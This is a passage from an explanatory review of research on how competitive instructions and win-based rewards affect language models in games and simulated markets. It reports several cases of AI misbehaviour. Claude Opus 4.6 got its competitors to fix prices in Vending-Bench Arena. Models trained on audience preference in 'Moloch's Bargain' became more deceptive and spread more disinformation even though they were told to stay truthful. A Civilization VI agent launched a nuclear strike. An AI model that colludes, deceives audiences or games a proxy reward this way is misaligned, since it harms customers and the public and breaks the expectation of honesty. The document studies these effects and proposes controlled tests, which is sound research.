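Patel's ratings measure success in the whole game, including the good team's attempts to expose liars, so a high rating may come from careful reasoning as much as from skilful deception. Every player also had copies of its own model as teammates, which could make coordination easier than in a mixed team. A researcher could test whether a model lies more than its role requires by counting the false claims it makes as a good player and repeating the games with an instruction to play honestly where possible.

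### Changing the goal and keeping the game

The experiments on relative rewards suggest a way to test instructions. In the farming game from the theory section, for example, an experimenter could tell a language model to earn as much as it can, to finish as far ahead of the other player as it can, or to maximise the two players' total. These instructions correspond, respectively, to an agent that ignores the other player's reward, subtracts it from its own, or adds it to its own.

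A model told to finish ahead is following its instruction correctly when it fights. If it is told only to earn as much as it can, and it fights a player it expects to farm, it earns 3 instead of 4. That choice would be better evidence that the model has a competitive habit or misunderstands the game.

Phelps and Russell (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-3.5, in *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics*. They had the model play the same games under prompts that described its attitude as cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the model divided a sum of money with someone who had no say. The descriptions changed the model's choices to some extent, more clearly in the division of money than in the repeated game. A prompt alone can therefore make a model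 more or less competitive, but GPT-3.5 is too old and the games too simple to show how large the effect would be in a current model playing StarCraft.

Vending-Bench Arena, from the testing company Andon Labs, is closer to a real contest but has a less informative design. Several models each run a simulated vending machine at the same location and try to finish with as much money as possible. They can compete on price and write to one another. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix their prices. It also sold stock at a high markup to a competitor that had run short. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so it is hard to tell how much of this conduct came from its own habits.

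The theory predicts price-fixing when rewards are not zero-sum. In the earlier example of two firms, an agreement to make 3 units each instead of 4 would raise each firm's profit from 16 to 18. If a firm cares only about the difference between the two profits, the agreement is worthless to it, since the difference is zero either way. An instruction to finish ahead of the competitors should therefore reduce price-fixing among all the sellers, though it would also give each seller a stronger reason to harm the others. Whether cooperation is good depends on how it affects those outside the agreement, and in the Arena, customers would pay higher prices.

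### Training on the results

Some researchers go further and train language models on the outcome of a contest, which brings back the problems of proxy rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. They then trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on what the audience preferred.

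The models became more persuasive and less honest. In the results that El and Zou highlight, training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, although a percentage this large can also come from a low starting rate. Training made the models less honest even though the prompts told them to stay truthful.

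Being chosen over a rival is a zero-sum reward, but El and Zou compared the trained models with the same models before training. That comparison measures the effect of training on the audience's choices but doesn't isolate the effect of having a rival. A model trained to get high ratings from the same audience, with no competing message, might learn to exaggerate just as much. Training one group of models on ratings and another on wins against a rival would test whether the rival adds to the exaggeration.

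Winning can also be too noisy a reward for a model to learn much from. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on six games in which players have hidden roles. One player learned while fixed language models controlled the others. The learner received 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, so its average reward equaled its win rate.

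The results differed greatly between games. In Werewolf, the win rate reached about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. In Avalon, where a good team goes on missions that hidden evil players try to sabotage, it rose from 23% to 39% but averaged only 25% over training. In One Night Werewolf, it ended close to where it had begun. Secret Hitler had the best result, with a final win rate of about 63%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its formal votes and policies give clearer evidence about who is on which side. Some of the swings may also reflect the learner's roles, which changed from game to game.

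One player's good reasoning may hardly affect the result of a group game. In Werewolf, a player may identify both werewolves and still lose because the others vote for someone else. If a better policy raises its side's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, an experimenter would need about 800 games with each policy for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Learning from these results is harder still, because the learning method must also determine which of the player's many remarks helped.

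Zhang and colleagues therefore rewarded intermediate skills. In one task, the model read part of a game of Avalon and guessed which team each player was on. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%, and three other models gained between 6 and 11 percentage points. In Werewolf, where the models had to find the wolves, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 46% to 65%. It also learned to make better use of evidence as evidence accumulated. Its accuracy rose from about 41% to 80% for the third mission of Avalon, and from 58% to 71% for the first.

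In early tests with another model, DeepSeek-7B, a shaped intermediate reward created a tradeoff between finding evil players and judging good ones accurately, so the researchers switched to rewarding plain accuracy. In separate tasks, models also learned to influence votes and team decisions, but those gains depended more on the exact reward and setting.

To turn better guesses into wins, a player must also act on them and persuade others. Zhang and colleagues connected these skills to the full game by training all the players on one side together, with rewards for both reading and influencing other players. They used win rate to check progress, not as the main reward. They report that this improved the models' play in full games, and that human judges rated the trained models as more strategic and persuasive.

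The gains carried over, but unlike in the first experiment, the models received rewards for specific skills and their teammates were learning alongside them. Training a whole side on wins alone would show how much of the improvement came from those rewards. The human ratings can't measure this, because a persuasive player may still persuade people to make the wrong choice.

### Two small demonstrations

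*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes 30 games of a battle royale in which eleven language models moved around one map, collected weapons and armour, and tried to stay inside a shrinking zone. GPT 5.4 killed the most opponents, 38 in all, but won only 2 games, while Grok 4.1 Fast won 13. If all eleven models had been equally good, each would have won between 2 and 3 games on average, so GPT 5.4 won no more than an equal share.

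Kills were a poor proxy for winning here, perhaps because each fight exposes a player to others nearby. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling opponents where it was, and it still won 5 games, the second most. The models all received the same basic task, so the difference between its behaviour and GPT 5.4's suggests that the two already had different habits.

Thirty games are enough to conclude that Grok's success was not luck, but not to rank most of the other models. The games were also not independent. Each model could edit a description of its own personality and a file of notes between matches, so an early decision to be friendly or violent could affect all the later games. To measure the effect of competitive instructions, an experimenter would need to clear these files, use the same starting positions for each instruction, and tell the same model to win, to survive,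 or to help as many players as possible survive. Counting attacks separately from kills would help distinguish an aggressive player from an accurate one. Detecting a change of 10 percentage points in how often a model starts a fight would take roughly 200 games per instruction.

The second demonstration is a single game of Civilization VI. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an agent that had built a strong trade network and was close to a diplomatic victory, but failed to notice that France was approaching a cultural victory. It finally recognised the threat and, after its other responses failed, built two nuclear devices and destroyed the city of Toulouse, but France still won by a different route.

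The agent's poor view of the game may explain the strike, which looks extremely aggressive. The agent received information only when it asked, and its basic summary listed its own score, gold and research but not its rivals' progress towards victory. Language models also tend to trust a visible score even when it is misleading, as the Freeciv tests showed. In another game, the agent built up its science while France spread its religion for 76 turns. A player who discovers a threat that late has fewer peaceful options left.

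In a controlled version, an experimenter could replay the game many times from a position saved well before the strike. In half the games, the experimenter would tell the agent to win, and in the other half, to develop its civilisation as well as possible. Within each half, some agents would get a report on every rival's progress each turn, while the others would have to ask for it. If the reports prevented most nuclear strikes under both instructions, the agent's late discovery of the threat would explain the strike better than its competitive goal would.
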